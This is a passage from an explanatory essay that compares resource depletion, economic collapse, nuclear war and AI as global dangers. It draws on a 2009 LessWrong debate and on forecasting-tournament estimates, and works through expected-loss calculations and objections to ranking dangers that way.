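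The opposite view is that resource limits matter less and less. *Ultimate Resource Peaking*, from the Center for Global Development, cites a study by Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, which found that the time an average person had to work to buy a basket of 50 commodities fell by 72% between 1980 and 2018. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* forecasts that the world's population will peak at around 10.5 billion, with more energy per person than today, barring a self-inflicted disaster such as nuclear war. Past price falls don't guarantee that resources will be cheap in future, and an average can hide people who got no richer. But anyone who ranks depletion first needs to explain why a trend that has lasted for decades is about to reverse, and so far those who predicted a date for depletion have been wrong.

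### Whether caution is the greater danger

In June 2009 the two sides debated the question on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members were already discussing how to make advanced AI safe. The debate began with rwallace's *Why safety is not safe* (2009), which opens with a story set in the year 3009. A librarian who travels by horse and cart has read of an age when people flew to the moon, but he never finds out why it ended. That civilisation ended because it ran out of oil and stopped making progress, not because of war or plague. Much later, humanity died out.

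The pseudonymous writer rwallace argues that people notice violent dangers and miss slow ones. In the early fifteenth century China had ocean-going ships at least as good as Europe's, but a hundred years later its great fleets were gone, for reasons historians still dispute. Europe kept exploring, so the world lost little. If a single global civilisation gave up in the same way, nobody else would be left to continue. He fears that humanity has a limited time to develop the technology to settle other planets, and that delaying technology for the sake of safety could use up that time. He adds that more than fifty million people already die every year for lack of better technology.

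The commenters disagreed about which danger was real. One called resource depletion "as real and immediate as gravity" and considered dangerous AI entirely hypothetical. Another thought depletion would bring temporary hardship, whereas badly designed AI could end everything. A third pointed out that both sides were extending trends into an unknown future.

They also disagreed about whether a collapsed civilisation could recover. Some argued that survivors might never rebuild, because miners have already taken the ore that people could reach with simple tools. Others replied that the steel and copper in a ruined city would be a better source of metal than most natural deposits. Use doesn't destroy metals, but it does scatter them, and collecting them takes energy. Fossil fuels are harder to replace because they can't be recycled once burned.

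One commenter, a doctoral student in sociology who claimed no special authority, put the chance that scarce resources would halve income per person in many rich countries within fifty years at less than 1%. If that did happen, he thought the chance of a large nuclear war between major powers was under 5%, which makes the chance of both less than 1 in 2,000. His estimate for the fall in income is reasonable given the historical record, in which falls of about half have happened only in the Second World War. The years since 2009 have passed without such a fall, but they are weak evidence for his estimate, because even if the true chance were 10%, the world would have a better than 96% chance of getting through the first seventeen years without one.

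The commenter most worried about oil wanted people to build advanced AI as fast as possible, before a "petrocollapse" made it impossible. He considered research on AI safety a waste of talent. Another commenter asked him more than once when the collapse would come, and he recommended a book by Dmitry Orlov but never gave a date. His advice depended on the date, because rushing makes sense only if the oil will run out before careful researchers could finish.

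Their disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let s be the yearly chance that civilisation stagnates or collapses for lack of resources, and suppose that a delay of D years lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by r. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the delay is worthwhile when

r > s × D

A 1% chance over fifty years is about 0.02% a year, so a ten-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points of danger. To offset that, the delay has to remove more than half of the risk of extinction from AI if that risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated in 2022, or a fifteenth of it if it is 3%, as the specialists estimated. Halving incomes is also much less bad than extinction, so the sociologist's estimate supports caution more strongly than these figures alone would. But rwallace was worried about every kind of stagnation, including the kind historians can't explain, and nobody in the discussion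 estimated how likely that was.

### Seven criteria

These writers rank the dangers by different criteria, so they often don't address each other's arguments. Staniford used severity and how much warning people would have, Pieńkowski looked for the danger that would come first, and the LessWrong members argued about probability and whether people could recover. Seven criteria cover most of what they say.

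| Criterion | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it within a stated period? | A recession is far more likely this decade than a global catastrophe |
| Severity | How much harm would it do? | Extinction is worse than any slump |
| Reversibility | Can people repair the damage, and how fast? | A country can default and recover, but compacted clay never holds as much water again |
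| Warning time | How long before the harm would people know? | Decades for a falling water table, weeks for a closed strait |
| Preparation time | How long does protection take? | Four or five years for a pipeline |
| Neglect | How little are people already doing? | Oil importers have shared emergency stocks since 1974 |
| Effect of extra effort | How much of the danger would more work remove? | None, if nobody knows what would help |

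Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning would come early enough to leave time to prepare. For AI, nobody knows how much warning there would be or how long preparation would take.

The first three criteria can be combined into an expected loss. If p is the chance of the event in a given year and L is the total harm it would do, including harm in later years, then

E = p × L

Suppose a flood has a 2% chance of hitting a town each year and would do $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the town would also lose $20 million of business in each of the ten years it takes to rebuild, the total loss from a flood rises to $700 million and the expected loss to $14 million a year. Irreversible harm counts for more because its losses last longer.

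Expected loss measures the size of a danger, but someone with money to spend also needs to know how much of the danger it would remove. If spending an extra amount c would remove a share f of the danger, the benefit per dollar is

B = E × f / c

Neglect matters in ranking dangers because the first measures against a danger are usually the cheapest and most effective. Suppose one danger has an expected loss of 400,000 lives a year and gets $1 billion a year, while another has an expected loss of 1.4 million and gets $100 billion. If doubling either budget cut the expected loss by a tenth, each extra billion would save 40,000 lives a year in the first case and 1,400 in the second. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* gives neglect as one reason why the organisation's list of pressing problems differs from the public's fears.

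The 2022 forecasting tournament shows the difference between the two measures. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, or the time of 100 additional researchers, superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and put AI second. One explanation is that they considered nuclear war the larger problem but thought AI got too little money.

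### The expected deaths from AI

The tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100 can be turned into expected deaths a year. The forecasters finished in late 2022, 78 years before the end of the century. If the yearly chance stays constant, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives

p = 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^(1/78) ≈ 0.0049%

Multiplying that yearly chance by eight billion people gives about 390,000 expected deaths a year. The specialists' estimate of 3% gives a yearly chance of 0.039%, or about 3.1 million expected deaths a year. These figures are averages over possible futures, and in nearly all of those futures AI doesn't wipe out humanity.

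Other estimates widen the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that, similar to the specialists' estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 655 answered a version of the main question limited to the next 100 years. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 14.4%.

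| Source of the estimate | Chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, mean | 14.4% in 100 years | Up to 12 million |
| AI researchers, median | 5% in 100 years | Up to 4.1 million |
| Specialists in the tournament, median | 3% by 2100 | 3.1 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% by 2100 | 390,000 |
| The fifth of superforecasters best at predicting others' answers, median | 0.088% by 2100 | 90,000 |

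The researchers' figures are upper limits because their question also covers permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody. The choice between median and mean also matters, because expected loss depends heavily on how high the highest answers are, and the median doesn't reflect that. If half of a group says 0.1% and half says 20%, the mean is about 10%. Someone who trusts everyone in the group equally should use that figure, or a lower one if they think the highest answers are careless.

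### Inputs that reverse the order

The superforecasters' estimate of the danger from AI is low enough that some ordinary dangers exceed it. The World Health Organization estimated that unsafe drinking water, poor sanitation and poor hygiene caused about 1.4 million deaths in 2019. If those deaths count as harm from water scarcity, it ranks above AI by the superforecasters' estimate and below it by the specialists'. But most of the people who died lacked clean pipes and toilets rather than water. If only deaths from depleted water supplies count, the figure is much lower, although nobody has a good estimate of it.

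The rank of economic collapse similarly depends on whether the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 counts as one. The famine killed around 30 million people, and output per person fell by well over a tenth. One such disaster every 78 years would mean about 385,000 deaths a year, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure for AI. People who blame the famine on dictatorship rather than on the economy will leave it out, and banking crises alone cause far fewer deaths.

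Nuclear war and AI can also change places in the ranking, depending on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction kills, which was not one of the tournament's questions. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI 2.13%. If every such catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth, or 800 million people, the expected toll by 2100, including deaths from extinction, is about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war. If each kills a fifth, the totals are 58 million for AI and 69 million for nuclear war. The order reverses at about 14% of humanity. These totals are rough because they rely on subtracting one median from another.

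The ranking also depends on the period considered. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, which is about 1,000 expected deaths a year. For the second half of the century, their estimates imply more than 500,000 a year. Someone who cares only about the next few years can therefore accept all of their forecasts and still rank AI below many everyday dangers.

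The definition of harm can change the order more than any other criterion. If only deaths count, an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive has an expected loss of zero, though many people would consider it a catastrophe. If extinction also counts as the loss of 100 billion people who would have been born later, the superforecasters' estimate for AI rises from 390,000 to more than 5 million lost lives a year.

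Leaving out future generations strengthens rwallace's case. The superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths from AI over the whole century, while rwallace counts fifty million deaths each year for lack of technology. On those figures, delaying a cure for everything by one year would lead to more deaths than AI is expected to cause. No technology will prevent all of those deaths at once, and by the specialists' estimate the expected deaths from AI equal nearly five years of them. But anyone who uses the superforecasters' numbers to argue for slowing AI has to count future generations or show that the delay would do little harm.

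### Objections to ranking by expected loss

When dangers are ranked by expected loss, a tiny chance of an enormous harm can outrank everything else. If someone claims that an experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a billion billion future lives, the expected loss is a million lives, which puts the claim above most real problems. Philosophers call a version of this Pascal's mugging. Ignoring every chance below some threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large danger can be divided into many small ones that are each below the threshold. Limiting how much future people can add to the expected loss works better, though any limit is arbitrary.

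The objection is convincing against claims of that kind but much less convincing against the estimates for AI. A yearly chance of 0.0049% is about 1 in 20,000. Roughly 1 in 8,500 Americans dies on the roads each year, and hardly anyone thinks that risk is too small to justify wearing a seat belt. The objection is stronger when the harm includes trillions of future lives, or when one donor claims to have changed the odds by a billionth.

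Another objection is that the inputs are guesses rather than frequencies. Astral Codex Ten notes that the tournament's two groups gave similar answers where they had clear past data, as with global warming and declared health emergencies, but disagreed about things that had never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous the world is in general. That kind of disagreement affects the size of every estimate more than their order. Taking a median also helps, because the Institute found that the groups' medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters on the questions that now have answers.

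How people express small chances could be a bigger problem. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and showed them examples of rare events. Replying to a reader's comment on the Institute's announcement, an employee expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and specialists, because they had thought about the subject more or were used to probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. If asking the question differently lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold, the expected loss would be about 390 lives a year. Estimates this uncertain can help identify which dangers deserve a closer look, but they can't be used to rank two dangers whose estimates are close.

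Separate estimates also ignore how one danger can lead to another. 80,000 Hours considers climate change unlikely to wipe out humanity but thinks it may make other threats worse. Suppose a depression has a 30% chance in the next decade, and a major war has a 5% chance with a depression and a 1% chance without one. The total chance of war is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. Preventing the depression would lower it to 1%, so more than half of the risk of war comes from the possible depression. An estimate of the expected loss from a depression will therefore be too low if it counts only bankruptcies and unemployment.

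The other dangers could also affect how soon advanced AI arrives. Staniford disagrees with writers who expected an oil shortage to bring back human labour. A company that replaces a security guard with a robot saves oil, because the guard drives and flies, while the robot needs only a little electricity. Expensive oil might therefore speed up automation, whereas a severe slump or a war over Taiwan would probably delay advanced AI.

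Finally, a society can work on several dangers at once. A government can pay for both pipelines and AI research, and pipeline engineers would not otherwise be studying how AI systems learn. A ranking matters most for money and people that could easily go elsewhere, such as a foundation's next grant or a student choosing a career. Even then, the top danger shouldn't get everything, because each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Hadshar adds that for an individual, being suited to the work can matter more than any of the forecasts.
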